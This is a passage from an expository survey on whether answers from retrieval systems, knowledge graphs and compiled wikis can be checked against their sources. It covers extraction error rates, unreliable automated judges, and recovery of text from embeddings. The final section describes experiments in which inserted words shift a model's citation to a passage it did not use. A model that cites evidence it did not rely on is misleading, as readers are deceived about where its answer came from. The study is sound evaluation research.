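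These words explain the adjustment, but not why the relevant passage scored 0.94 to begin with. *IMRNNs* also acknowledges that some words, such as "Innate", are noise that users often need to filter out. This is a serious weakness for checking, because if a person keeps "Peso" and discards "Airport", the explanation will look sensible even if the search was not. The evidence for readability consists of a few selected queries, with no test on users.

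Splitting embeddings into concepts can help explain why a search missed a passage. Park and colleagues used this method and had a language model describe the concepts active in each embedding. For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", their search model missed a passage explaining that viruses need a living host. The query and a top-ranked wrong passage shared a concept described as "Immune system influenced by stress and lifestyle". The right passage had a concept for viruses that need host cells, but that concept was not active in the query. This explains the miss much better than two similarity scores would, and it identifies a problem that an engineer could investigate.

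A reviewer can also switch off a concept and see how the search results change. In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) split each embedding into 32 active features from a list of 12,288. They switched off a feature labelled "Industrial Safety" for a query about updated safety guidelines for heavy machinery operators. The first result dropped to ninth place, and sentences about regulations moved up. This is similar to deleting a date condition from a SQL query to see what comes back.

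The labels are less dependable than a SQL condition. A language model wrote them after reading the sentences that activated each feature most strongly. Some features combine unrelated things, such as one that responds to "Ajax" whether the text is about the football club, the ship or the Greek hero. Shin and Kim tested one embedding model and did not test the labels on users.

Vec2text is a method that tries to recover the text behind an embedding. It trains one model to guess the text, then embeds the guess and compares the result with the original embedding. A second model uses the difference to revise the guess, and the process repeats. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) describes these steps in a replication of the original work.

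In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the method to texts of 60 to 80 characters, with up to five rounds of revision. They recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small embeddings, exactly apart from differences in capital letters and surrounding spaces. They studied this as a privacy risk, since a company that stores only embeddings may be storing readable text without realising it.

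Recovering text from embeddings offers less to someone checking an answer, because a vector index normally keeps the text anyway. A failed recovery might show that an embedding had lost a date or a number, but the recovery model could equally be at fault. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure names or numbers separately, and their texts were far shorter than a typical chunk. Even perfect recovery would only show what an embedding contains, and a reviewer would still have to work out why that embedding ranked above another.

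Of these studies, only the one by Park and colleagues tested explanations on people. Its participants, who predicted the rankings well, were six graduate students in machine learning. No comparison group saw the passages without the descriptions, so it is unclear how much the descriptions helped. The students also did not have to judge whether an answer was correct or whether important evidence was missing.

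READ has the same gap. Tamang and colleagues show that a reviewer could repeat an agent's searches, but they did not measure how many errors auditors found using the logs.

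## Does the readable store say what the sources say?

A citation in a vector index or a folder of original files normally leads to the source's own words. In a knowledge graph or a compiled wiki, it leads to statements that a language model wrote after reading the sources. An answer can match a wiki page exactly even when the page misreports the paper it cites, so these statements must be checked against their sources, a step that is mostly unnecessary for copied passages.

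*LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (2026) gives a small example. A company report puts net cash at SEK 27.1 billion, with 27.5 in brackets, and a model records 27.2 in the graph. If an assistant later answers from that graph, the error travels like this:

| Stage | Text | What a reader sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company report | "Net cash was SEK 27.1 (27.5) bn" | The right figure |
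| Graph | Net cash → has_value → SEK 27.2 bn | A clear fact with no sign of a problem |
| Answer | "Net cash was SEK 27.2 billion", citing the graph | A citation that matches the answer |

The reader has to open the report to find the error, whereas with a vector index the citation would have led directly to the sentence in the report.

A program can catch this mistake by searching the source passage for "27.2", which isn't there. The same test would pass 27.5, because that number appears in the passage in brackets. Bracketed figures in reports of this kind are usually the previous year's, so the graph would then hold a number from the source attached to the wrong year.

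### Errors in knowledge graphs

Recent studies report error rates from under 1% to 22% for graphs that models extract from text, largely because they count different things.

*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports one of the lower error rates. A research agent extracted 6,014 links while working on 100 tasks, and 2.4% of the links were faulty. Most of these (1.48% of all links) went beyond what the evidence stated. Another 0.65% had no basis in the evidence, and 0.27% got the direction or meaning of a relationship slightly wrong.

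The failure rate also depends on how strict the test is. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), a model had to supply a quotation for every link, and a program scored how closely the quotation matched the paper's text, from 0 to 100. With a pass mark of 80, 1.44% of the quotations failed, compared with 0.63% at a pass mark of 70. Both percentages exclude text about tables and figures, which raised the failure rate sharply when it was included.

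A link can be wrong even when its quotation is genuine. For example, a naming error can attach a true statement to the wrong company. *FIRME* (2026), which builds graphs for investors, also tests whether the system gives each company or product its correct standard name. In one comparison, GPT-5.4-mini got 22.16% of these names wrong, although its rate of untraceable content was only 5.87%. Microsoft's GraphRAG software, running the same model, got fewer names wrong (17.0%) but had more untraceable content (11.5%). These tests don't cover whether a relationship follows from its quotation, or whether the graph is complete.

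People who compare the links with the source can find subtler errors. In *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas*, Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues (2026) checked 64 links by hand, separately judging the two named things in each link and the relationship between them. Of these 192 parts, 165 fully matched the source passage, 15 were vaguer than it, 8 changed its meaning (by dropping a condition, for example), and 4 had no basis in it. A check only for invented content would have missed 23 of the 27 flawed parts.

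Half of the 64 links came from questions on which the graph had failed, so the graph's overall error rate is probably lower than this sample suggests. The relationship was the part of a link most often flawed, with problems in 13 of the 64.

Errors can also enter after extraction, when the system decides which names refer to the same thing. Abolhasani and colleagues inspected 249 of these decisions in a graph of three technical standards. Eleven (4.4%) merged different things, and 16 (6.4%) introduced a mistake into a description. If a system merged "annual leave" with "parental leave", every rule about one would become a rule about the other. Someone who checked only that each rule's quotation was genuine would miss the error.

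### Errors in descriptions and wiki pages

Models also write the descriptions that help people find stored material. *Faithful or Findable?* (Terrenzi and Ayvaz, 2026) tested six ways of generating titles, descriptions and keywords for datasets. For a sample of 150 datasets, one language model split the generated text into single claims, and a model judged each claim against the evidence.

The least faithful method gave the writing model only the existing metadata and asked it to make the dataset easier to find. The evidence fully supported 52.8% of the resulting claims and contradicted 5.2%. Most of the rest might have been true but weren't stated in the metadata. When the model also received a profile of the dataset's contents, support rose to 81.5% and contradictions fell to 0.6%.

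Part of this gap may come from how the study measured support. The judge compared each description with the evidence its writer had received. A claim that was true of the dataset but missing from the old metadata would fail under the first method and could pass under the second.

The least faithful method also gave the best search results. It raised the ranking score for keyword search from 0.449 to 0.478 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it also did best with embeddings. Terrenzi and Ayvaz suggest that some invented details helped because they matched people's queries. A store can become easier to search as its descriptions become less accurate, so a developer who measured only search quality could mistake this for an overall improvement.

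Even an agent that could explore the whole dataset produced descriptions with only 64.6% of claims supported. It ran on a different model from the other methods, though, which may partly explain the result.

Chen, Wang and Que (2026), in *EvoWiki*, compiled wikis from meeting records, had a model answer questions from the wiki alone, and traced the wrong answers to their causes. Of 212 wrong answers, 54.2% went wrong while the system was building the wiki. The largest single cause was omission, at 27.4%. In another 15.1% of cases the system failed to replace an outdated claim, and in 11.8% it distorted a fact.

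A reader can check every sentence on a page, find them all correct, and still not know what the page omits. Huerta (2026), in *WiCER*, calls the loss of critical facts during compilation the "compilation gap". *Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (2026) describes how Huerta's system writes a page. A model extracts facts from each article, and a program ranks them by relevance to the page's subject. The system then adds them in order until the page reaches a length limit, and leaves out the rest.

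The readable store therefore also has a cutoff, like the one that hid the 2026 leave rule in the vector index. This cutoff applies before anyone has asked a question, so the system can't select facts by their relevance to the question. Huerta's system can "pin" facts so that they must appear on the page, but someone or something has to identify them first.

Such omissions may have lowered the score of Ming and colleagues' own wiki on questions that needed only one document. It scored 76.0%, compared with 78.3% for HippoRAG 2, a graph-based system. Ming and colleagues attribute the gap to small details in the original article that wiki pages sometimes leave out. The wiki did better on questions that combined several documents.

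### Errors in plain text

Text can be wrong before any model rewrites it. In the Gujarat accounts that Tamang and colleagues studied, an interest rate of 11.00 became 1100 because the program that converted the PDF put the digits in one table cell and the decimal point in the cell below. Every search method then ran on text containing the wrong figure.

Tamang and colleagues found damage in 3.0% of the rows that contained numbers, and an error of magnitude like this one in 0.09%, or 11 rows. Nearly all the detached decimal points were in two of the statements in the accounts, so a question about either one was much riskier than the averages suggest. In an early test, they recorded a failure for a system that had found the right lines and read them correctly, because the text itself was wrong. The percentages are for one document and one converter, which they had chosen because it kept figures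 next to their row labels better than three alternatives.

A wiki compiled from this text could make the damage harder to see. A person who reads the converted table might notice a stray decimal point under 1100 and open the PDF. If a model copied the number into a sentence without the stray point, a reader of the wiki would not have that clue.

Bad conversion can also make correct material look false. An automated audit of 50 survey papers reported that 17.0% of their citations led to nothing, but its corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), withdrew the result. The PDF text had lost spaces, which broke the identifiers of real references, and the program had also counted pieces of tables as references. Anyone who checks a wiki against converted PDFs could make the same kind of mistake.

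Figures and diagrams add another step, because a model has to describe them in words before it can extract facts. Abolhasani and colleagues found that their system recovered 47 facts this way from part of a technical standard. The source supported 42 of them, so leaving out the figures would have lost many more good facts than doubtful ones.

### When answers become evidence

Some wikis also save their answers and search results, either as new pages or as additions to existing ones, and use them to answer later questions. This practice is called write-back.

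Wen and Ku (2026) demonstrate this in *Knowledge Compounding* with four questions about OpenClaw, the agent program described earlier. Their wiki began with pages compiled from one PDF manual. The first question asked who had developed OpenClaw, and the system saved its answer as a new page. It used that page to answer the second question, about the developer's other projects. The third question repeated the second after a restart. This time the system found the wiki insufficient, searched the web and added five facts to the developer's page. It answered the fourth question, about what the developer had done before joining OpenAI, by reading that page.

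The system had therefore written the evidence for the fourth answer itself, partly from web results. If one of the five added facts had been wrong, the fourth answer could have repeated the error and cited a page containing it. In *DeepRefine*, Huang, Bai and colleagues say that missing, incorrect and redundant content in such stores compounds with repeated use.

*Beyond Memory* (Saboia Moreira and Sweet, 2026) reports a case in which false results entered a wiki. Two researchers were testing a program that read company websites and answered a fixed set of questions. Their wiki recorded that the program had answered all 20 questions in each of two experiments. Later, one of the researchers noticed that an answer in another experiment listed "Prior knowledge" as its source, which meant the model had answered from memory.

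The researcher checked the saved records of the earlier runs and found that the program had counted replies such as "not visible on this page" as answers. Only 14 answers in one experiment and 12 in the other rested on evidence from the websites. After a repair, the program scored 18 in both experiments. The wiki had reported the program's score accurately, so comparing the page with the score would not have revealed the error. The researcher could correct the figures because the wiki's owners had kept the individual replies as well as the totals.

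### Overwriting old claims or keeping them

When a source changes or someone finds an error, the wiki's owner must decide what to do with the old claim. Saboia Moreira and Sweet keep old claims, so their wiki still contains the 20 out of 20 results, alongside the audit and the corrected scores, to let later readers learn what went wrong. They contrast this with LLM Wiki v2, another version of Karpathy's design, which replaces outdated claims with newer ones that have higher confidence scores.

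Overwriting an old claim with a new one gives readers a shorter page with one current answer. But if the new claim is the mistaken one, nothing on the page contradicts it any longer. A version history may still hold the old text, but a reader needs a reason to look there. Keeping both claims on the page preserves the contradiction, but a model may use the wrong one.

Chen and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their system labels a replaced claim "Overturned", records when it stopped being valid and links it to its successor. It also links each claim to the part of the meeting it came from. At most one version of a claim can be active, but the system can still use older versions to answer questions about the past.

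In one example, a project's main launch risk changed twice over several meetings. The wiki gave the latest risk, while GraphRAG and a model that read the full meeting records both gave the one before it. Across six test sets, the wiki averaged 60.1% with this labelling and 51.5% without it. The labels helped only when the system recognised that a claim had changed, and its failures to do so caused the 15.1% of errors mentioned above.

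Old claims can also survive because other pages depend on them. *Memory as Metabolism* (2026) proposes protecting a wiki's most referenced entries, since deleting them would break the pages that refer to them. It also warns that the dominant interpretation may gain increasing protection while newer evidence against it becomes easier to dismiss. The number of links to a claim shows how much the wiki relies on it but is a poor guide to whether it is true.

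### What the remedies catch

The most direct way to keep a readable store faithful to its sources is to attach a source quotation to every statement. *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a test in which a program checks that the quotation occurs word for word in the source, and a language model then judges whether it supports the statement. The first step catches invented quotations and takes almost no computation. The second can catch distortions, such as a net cash figure taken from the wrong year, though the judging model can also make mistakes.

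People make these errors too. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports a similar check on its own first draft. The check required a quotation from the source for every numerical claim. Five of the 15 claims failed and had to be rewritten, even though their writer had read the papers and worked carefully. One contradicted its source, and four were broader than the evidence. Comparing a sentence with a quotation is quick, but it can't reveal facts that the page omits.

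Ming and colleagues keep the full source articles beside their wiki, which lets a reader find omissions and conversion errors, provided the originals include the PDFs as well as the text extracted from them. This remedy takes the most work, because a person has to read the source without knowing what is missing.

A second document can expose a misreading of the first. It can also support a claim that went beyond the first, as often happened in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, where later searches confirmed links that had gone beyond their original evidence. But agreement is weak evidence if the sources are not independent. A wiki page and a saved answer based on that page will agree even if both are wrong. To check for independence, a person usually has to work out where each source got its information.

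Automatic consistency checks are good at finding broken structure. In Ming and colleagues' wikis, links to pages that didn't exist made up 29.1% to 63.8% of detected errors, and badly formed references another 18.9% to 28.5%. A program can find and repair many of these without human help. The wikis' error-correction system relies on a language model to handle unsupported facts and contradictions between pages. It also turns recurring mistakes into written rules for the model that compiles later pages. Without this system, scores on three question sets fell by 3.4 to 4.0 points.

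A store can be consistent and still be wrong. *TRIAGE* (2026) distinguishes three questions: whether the source supports a fact, whether the fact follows the graph's rules, and whether it contradicts other facts. The false net cash figure of 27.2 follows the rules, and it contradicts another fact only if the graph also contains the right figure.

A person can't realistically check every fact in a large wiki. Ming and colleagues' wiki had 5,825 pages, and the page described earlier listed six key facts. If every page had six and each took a minute to compare with its source, checking them all would take about 580 hours. Checking a random sample of 300 facts would take five hours. If about 5% of the facts were wrong, the checker could use the sample to estimate that rate to within roughly 2.5 percentage points, but would correct only about 15 of some 1,750 errors. To estimate omissions, the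 checker would also need to sample facts from the original documents and look for each one in the wiki.

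## Are claims better supported by the items they cite?

An answer's citations help a checker only if its claims follow from the text they cite. Suppose an assistant cites the rule "From January 2026 staff may carry over three days". A claim with that citation could get any of four verdicts:

| Claim in the answer | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Staff may carry over three days in 2026 | Supported |
| Staff may carry over three days in 2026 if their manager agrees | Partly supported |
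| Staff may carry over five days in 2026 | Contradicted |
| Unused sick leave expires in December | Unsupported |

*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) first reported that a wiki's citations supported its claims about twice as often as a vector index's did, but this result came from an error in the scoring script, and Cochran has since withdrawn it. There is some reason to expect a compiled wiki to do well on this check, because its pages state facts in short sentences, much like the claims in an answer, whereas a passage from a research paper may surround the same fact with details of method. Cochran had suggested an explanation of this kind for the result, and has withdrawn that as well.

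### A wiki and a vector index on the same 24 papers

Cochran's study covered 24 research papers, eight each on AI ethics and law, climate science and precision medicine. Claude Opus 4.7 compiled the wiki and answered the same 13 questions with both the wiki and the vector system. The vector system searched once per question, using embeddings and word matching, and a reranker chose the best five chunks. With the wiki, an agent had up to 30 turns to list the pages, read the ones it chose and write an answer. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 1 to 10 on several criteria, with the system names removed.

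Cochran preregistered the study, filing the predictions and scoring rules publicly in advance. On four questions that required several papers, Cochran predicted that the wiki would score at least 2 points higher than the vector system both for connecting the papers and for organising the answer. The wiki scored 9.88 for connecting papers and the vector system scored 3.25, but the wiki's lead for organisation was only 1.6 points, less than predicted.

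Cochran also predicted that the vector system's answers to three single-fact questions would be at least as well grounded in their sources as the wiki's. The vector system scored 0.67 points higher, but one of the two judges preferred the wiki, and three questions is a very small sample.

The last prediction was that the wiki would take many tokens to build but few to use. Building it took 905 million tokens, compared with 1.4 million for the vector index. Most of the wiki's tokens came from repeat readings, which providers bill at about a tenth of the normal rate, but even after adjustment for that discount, the wiki took roughly 100 times as many as the index. The prediction was wrong about use, because the agent consumed about 127,000 tokens per question, 21 times the vector system's 6,000. No number of questions would therefore make up for the tokens spent building the wiki.

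A single search is a weak baseline for questions that need several papers, so Cochran also tried a variant in which Claude split each question into two to five smaller ones and ran the vector search for each. This variant scored 9.50 for connecting papers, closing about 94% of the gap between the single search and the wiki. It used six times as many tokens as the single search, but less than a third as many as the wiki.

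Most of the wiki's advantage may therefore come from searching more than once, which a developer can also do with a vector index. Length is another possible explanation, because a longer answer has more room to connect papers. The answers averaged 385 words with the single search, 604 with the split questions and 740 with the wiki, and Cochran didn't control for length.

The questions also leaned towards the wiki, since Cochran had labelled eight of the 13 in advance as likely to favour it. The wiki run began 77 minutes before the registration, which broke the study's own rule. The early start probably matters little, because Cochran had fixed the questions and scoring criteria 43 hours earlier and no judge had scored anything yet.

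### What a cut at 1,500 characters did to the result

The scores for connecting papers don't cover citations, so Cochran added an analysis that was not in the registered plan. Claude split the answers into 466 single claims. GPT-5.4 then compared each claim that had a citation with the cited text and gave it one of the four verdicts.

In the first run, the script passed on only the first 1,500 characters of each cited passage. The vector system's chunks were about 2,500 characters long, and the wiki's excerpts were about 430. This cut off part of the evidence for 128 of the vector system's 132 cited claims, but for none of the wiki's 241.

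Cochran found the mistake by asking two people, neither of them an author, to judge 100 of the claims. For 14 claims from the vector system, both people found support where GPT-5.4 had found none. In 13 of these cases, some of the claim's key terms appeared only after the cut. When Cochran ran the scoring again on the full passages, the ranking of the two systems reversed:

| Cited claims | Vector index | Wiki |
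| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported, first run | 18.9% | 40.2% |
| Supported, corrected run | 53.8% | 41.5% |
| Partly supported, corrected run | 31.1% | 51.0% |
| Unsupported, corrected run | 12.1% | 7.1% |
| Supported, first annotator | 78% | 78% |
| Supported, second annotator | 78% | 86% |

Random variation in the scoring model cannot explain the reversal. Running the model again on the shortened passages changed 19 of the vector system's 132 verdicts, while running it on the full passages changed 57.

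The vector system does better under the corrected scoring, but the annotators' labels deserve more weight. The two annotators agreed with each other on 94 of the 100 claims, while the corrected scorer matched one of them on only 69 and the other on 65. The scorer was stricter, often marking claims as partly supported when the annotators considered them fully supported. By the annotators' labels, the two systems were level or the wiki was slightly ahead. They judged only 50 claims from each system, so the difference has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and either system could easily have a modest advantage that this sample doesn't show.

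The annotators also found fewer completely unsupported claims in the wiki's answers (6% or 10%, compared with 16%). Chance could explain that difference too.

Percentages don't show how much a reader has to check. The wiki's answers averaged 18.5 cited claims each and the vector system's 10.2. Under the corrected scoring, 17 of the wiki's cited claims and 16 of the vector system's were unsupported, so a reader would have to check nearly twice as many claims in the wiki's answers to find about the same number of unsupported ones. The wiki's answers also contained about six uncited claims each, compared with one or two for the vector system.

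Cochran did not test whether the wiki's pages matched the papers, so a reader who finds that a page supports a claim still has to check the page against the papers.

Some of the errors were easy to miss. One wiki answer gave a p-value of 0.057 where the cited page had 0.066. An answer from the vector system described attacks as able to overcome a defence that, according to the cited passage, stopped them.

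The variant that split each question had the worst citations of the three under the corrected scoring, with 32.4% of its cited claims supported and 32.0% unsupported. No person checked these verdicts, but they suggest that an answer can connect papers well without being well supported. The variant nearly matched the wiki at connecting papers by searching more widely, but more of its citations would have been useless to a reader.

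### A clinical graph with verified identifiers

The evidence looks stronger for one knowledge graph. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) presents HEG-TKG, a system designed to help doctors distinguish between similar rare neuromuscular diseases, such as Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy. Language models extracted links from abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and the researchers added facts from established medical references. Every extracted link carries the PubMed identifier of its source, which leads to exactly one paper.

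Each link also has a grade. Gold means the fact came from an established reference or was confirmed in the literature. Silver means at least two models or two papers agreed on it, and bronze means one model found it in one paper. About 89% of the links the system retrieved in testing were bronze.

In the test, GPT-4.1 answered each of 36 clinical scenarios under three conditions: with no retrieval, with text passages from a vector search, and with evidence from the graph.

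The graph answers cited 203 PubMed identifiers, and a program that looked them up found that all existed and belonged to the right medical field. When Ahmed and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to cite papers from memory, it produced 577 identifiers, and 15.3% were relevant. Most of the others led to real papers on unrelated subjects, so a doctor who checked only that the papers existed would have accepted them.

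This difference is large and useful, but it is between looking sources up and recalling them from memory. With the graph, the model was given the identifiers and only needed to copy them accurately.

Only 37% of the claims in the graph answers had an identifier. Ahmed and colleagues still describe the answers as 100% verifiable, because the system stores the evidence it supplied for each one. That evidence averaged 181 links and 199 papers per scenario, so a reader would have a lot to search to find the source of one uncited claim. The source may not be there at all, because the model had instructions to add its own clinical knowledge where the graph had gaps, and to mark those additions.

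### What "99% agreement" means

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether the cited papers supported the claims. GPT-4.1, which had written the answers, compared 200 cited claims with the abstracts of the papers they cited. It classified 53% as following directly from the abstract, 46% as neutral and 1% as contradicting it. Their summary reports 99% agreement, which counts the neutral claims as agreeing.

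A neutral verdict was supposed to mean that the abstract covered the topic without stating the claim. That can be harmless, because the full paper may state a fact that its abstract leaves out. But one of the neurologists in the study had separately flagged two papers that the system cited wrongly, and the model gave a neutral verdict to all seven claims in the sample that cited them. A citation to the wrong paper therefore counts towards the 99% unless the paper contradicts the claim.

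Readers could not avoid this problem by trusting the grades. None of the seven gold citations in the sample had an abstract that directly supported the claim, while 67% of the bronze citations did. Five of the gold citations were to the same care guideline. Its abstract describes how the document is organised and gives few clinical facts, so those claims may well be correct even though the abstract doesn't directly support them. The other two were to a paper on a form of myasthenia gravis, one of the two papers the neurologist had flagged. The system had offered it as gold evidence for a claim about Guillain-Barré syndrome, a different disease.

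In one of the two contradictions, the answer gave the share of patients with a certain antibody as about 6%, but the figure in the cited abstract was 4.2%. A reader with the identifier could find this error in under a minute. That is a good argument for attaching identifiers to claims, and it applies equally to claims based on plain text.

### Does traceability require a graph?

Ahmed and colleagues go further and conclude that "traceability requires graph structure, not just document access". Their evidence is that when the model received text passages from much the same sources as the graph, its answers contained no PubMed identifiers.

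However, Ahmed and colleagues had cut the abstracts into passages of 500 characters and supplied them without identifiers. The model could therefore have given a PubMed identifier only from memory, which the other tests had shown to be unreliable. They also told the model to preserve the identifiers in its evidence when it used the graph, but with the text they asked it to name its source where possible, in phrases such as "per GeneReviews" (a medical reference work).

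A vector index can store a paper's identifier beside each chunk, as OpenAI's service does with file names. A fair test would put that identifier at the top of each passage and give the model the same instruction to cite it. Cochran's vector system cited a source for 88% of its claims, so a system can trace most of its claims to a source without a graph. The questions were different, so the 88% is not directly comparable with HEG-TKG's 37%.

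In *The Anatomy of a Trustworthy AI Answer*, Singh and Chinapla Bharamappa (2025) describe the output of vector-based RAG as "convincing but untraceable" and say a knowledge graph provides a verifiable trail of evidence. "Untraceable" fits a vector system that hides its sources, but not one that displays each retrieved chunk with its file name, even if the answer is wrong.

The neurologists' ratings in HEG-TKG don't settle the question either. Three neurologists rated how far they could trace each answer's claims to published sources, on a scale from 1 to 5, but they rated only the graph answers and the answers written without retrieval, not the ones based on text passages.

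| Rater | Answers in the set | No retrieval | Graph | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior neurologist | 36 | 2.35 | 4.00 | 1.65 |
| First-year trainee | 72 | 3.03 | 3.69 | 0.67 |
| Neuromuscular specialist | 11 | 2.50 | 3.80 | 1.30 |

All three raters preferred the graph answers on this point, and chance is unlikely to explain any of the three differences. But the design nearly guaranteed this result, because the graph answers contained PubMed identifiers and the others had none. The raters didn't see which system had written an answer, though the identifiers would have made it easy to guess. All three are co-authors of the paper, and the specialist had helped to refine 22 of the scenarios.

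Another reason the scores are hard to interpret is that they seem to combine two judgements, whether a claim has a source and whether it needs one. On the written scale, 1 means that no claim is traceable and 3 means that about half have sources. The answers without retrieval had no identifiers, yet averaged between 2.35 and 3.03. The trainee also marked the graph answers down for citing facts that any specialist knows.

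Raters were told to pick one claim from each answer, look for it in PubMed and record how long that took. The paper does not report those times, which would have been better evidence than the ratings. Its claim that the graph cuts checking time by roughly 50% to 64% is based on an estimate.

### Why automated judges mislead

Having people compare every claim with its source is slow, so most studies have a language model do it. Ahmed and colleagues tested this practice by having three small models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku) rate the answers from all three conditions on the same scale the neurologists used. In a second round, each model also received a report showing whether each PubMed identifier in the answer was real and relevant.

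| Average score for verifiability | No retrieval | Text passages | Graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges saw only the answer | 4.34 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Judges also saw the report | 1.38 | 1.43 | 4.65 |

In the first round, the judges gave high marks to answers with no checkable citations. They had no access to PubMed, so they could only go by whether the text sounded well sourced. Their agreement with one another was slightly below chance, at −0.09 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

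Agreement among the judges rose to 0.89 in the second round, but the new instructions also told them to give a 1 or 2 to an answer with no identifiers and a 4 or 5 to an answer whose identifiers were mostly real and relevant. Ahmed and colleagues treat the higher agreement as confirmation that the gap between the systems is real. However, the judges agreed because they were all following the same rule, which a short program could have applied.

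The report was also unfair to the answers based on text passages. If an answer had no identifiers, the report stated that all its clinical claims relied on "unverifiable parametric knowledge", meaning the model's memory, which was false for answers written from retrieved text. The 1.43 therefore reflects the missing identifiers and doesn't measure whether the passages supported the claims.

Larger models also had trouble judging grounding. In Cochran's study, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how well each answer was grounded in its sources. The rank correlation between their ratings was 0.04, where 1 means they ranked the answers in the same order and 0 means no relationship. On one question, GPT-5.4 gave the vector system 9 and the wiki 6, while Gemini gave them 4 and 10. Across all 13 questions, GPT-5.4 rated the vector system higher and Gemini rated the wiki higher, so the winner in a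 study with only one of these judges would have depended on which one it used.

The same two judges agreed well (0.81) on how far an answer connected different papers, which a judge can roughly assess by counting the papers it brings together. To score "groundedness", a judge has to give one number for a dozen or more claims, some with good citations, some with bad ones and some with none. Two judges can weigh these very differently. The vagueness of this criterion plausibly explains the disagreement, but four criteria are too few to prove it.

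Splitting an answer into single claims makes the task more concrete, but the scorer also needs the full evidence. In Cochran's test, it was given truncated passages, and people who read the full passages agreed with its first set of verdicts on only about half the claims. The scorer gave the same verdict 86% to 90% of the time when Cochran repeated the same requests, but repetition could not reveal the problem because the evidence was incomplete every time.

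The scorer also made mistakes unrelated to missing text. In its first run, it marked an answer's risk ratio of 1.38 as contradicting the source's figure of 1.37. The source's table contained both figures, for two definitions of the outcome, and the answer had reported both correctly.

Automated judging can work when the judge has something definite to compare answers with. Ming and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a list of the facts that a correct answer should contain. Its scores matched those of three of the researchers, who did not know which system had written each answer, in 89.6% of 240 cases. But the model judged only whether each answer was correct, not whether the citations supported it.

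### More accurate answers from wikis

Several studies from 2026 report that compiled wikis give better answers than vector search, especially when a question requires several documents. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that combine two to four facts, Ming and colleagues' wiki scored 0.739 out of 1 and ordinary vector search scored 0.611. On questions that required four or more documents and concerned the work of five Chinese prose writers, the wiki scored 55.4% and vector search 35.0%.

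These scores don't take citations into account. In another of their tests, the same language model answered 54.6% of the questions exactly right without retrieving anything, so the system had no evidence to offer anyone who wanted to check those answers.

*Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (Wright, 2026) comes closer to measuring support. Claude Opus 5 answered 59 questions about a university course, once with a compiled wiki and once with chunks from a vector search. A single judge, GPT-5 mini, gave the wiki answers an average of 9.95 out of 10 and the vector answers 9.05. It also rated 98% of the wiki answers, but only 81% of the vector answers, as relying entirely on the material Claude had received.

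However, retrieval could not fail in the wiki condition, because the model received the same wiki pages for every question and those pages covered everything the questions asked about. The vector index seems to have held extracts from the same wiki, since it returned the wiki's index and navigation pages when it missed the right page. If so, the study compared whole pages with extracts from them, and provides little evidence about whether a wiki is better than a vector index of the original lectures.

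Of the study's 11 vector answers that went beyond their material, nine came from searches that had found relevant passages, but the model added details of its own. Wright suggests that a model given isolated chunks tends to fill in the surrounding context. Alternatively, the model may have added just as much in the wiki condition, where the fuller pages were more likely to contain what it added. In either case, better retrieval would have fixed only two of the 11 answers.

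Cochran describes two other comparisons from 2026. In the first, Bailing Zhang tested a wiki of Chinese universities' grant policies against another system on 28 questions. On citation recall, which measures how fully an answer cites the evidence it should, the wiki scored 0.242 and the other system scored 0.095. This is the most relevant result for checking answers, but the other system used BM25, which is also a readable search, so the study compares two readable stores. Even the wiki left out most of the expected citations.

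In the second, Huerta gave a model the whole wiki to read at once. Its answers scored 4.38 out of 5, compared with 4.08 for RAG, but scored lower than RAG's when the collection grew.

Higher accuracy leaves fewer errors to find, but neither Ming and colleagues nor Wright measured how many of the remaining errors readers could catch by checking the citations. Suppose one system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its citations let readers catch 15 of the 20 errors. Another answers 90 correctly, but the citations for its wrong answers are convincing, so readers catch only two of the 10 errors. Readers would end up believing eight wrong answers from the second system and five from the first, even though the second is more accurate.

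## Did the model use the evidence it shows?

A language model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can name the capital without using the passages it receives. If it then cites a passage that states the same fact, the citation supports the claim but misleads the reader about where the answer came from. The reader can't tell from the answer and the passage whether the model used the passage, because that depends on what happened inside the model.

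Whether a model used the evidence it cites matters when that evidence changes. Suppose a company cuts the carry-over limit in its handbook from five days to three. A model that uses the handbook will change its answer, but one that answers "five" from memory may not, even though both citations looked equally good before the change.

Wallat and colleagues gave the definition of a faithful citation that later studies build on. It has three conditions:

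- the cited document was among those the model received;
- the document supports the statement;
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

A reader can check the first two conditions, but testing whether a document affected the answer takes an experiment. Some systems fail that condition by design because they write the answer first and then look for a supporting document. Systems that give the model documents before it answers are harder to judge.

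### Moving a citation with four words

In one experiment, researchers tried to change a model's citation without changing its answer. They had the model answer a question and cite its passages, copied a few words of the answer into a passage it hadn't cited, and asked the question again. The original source was still there, so a model that cites the passage it used should cite it again.

In 2024, Wallat and colleagues ran this test on Command R+, which Cohere had trained to cite sources. The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, and 57% of the time when it was relevant but previously uncited. The often-quoted "up to 57%" therefore comes from the worst of several conditions, for one model that is now old.

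Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary instead.

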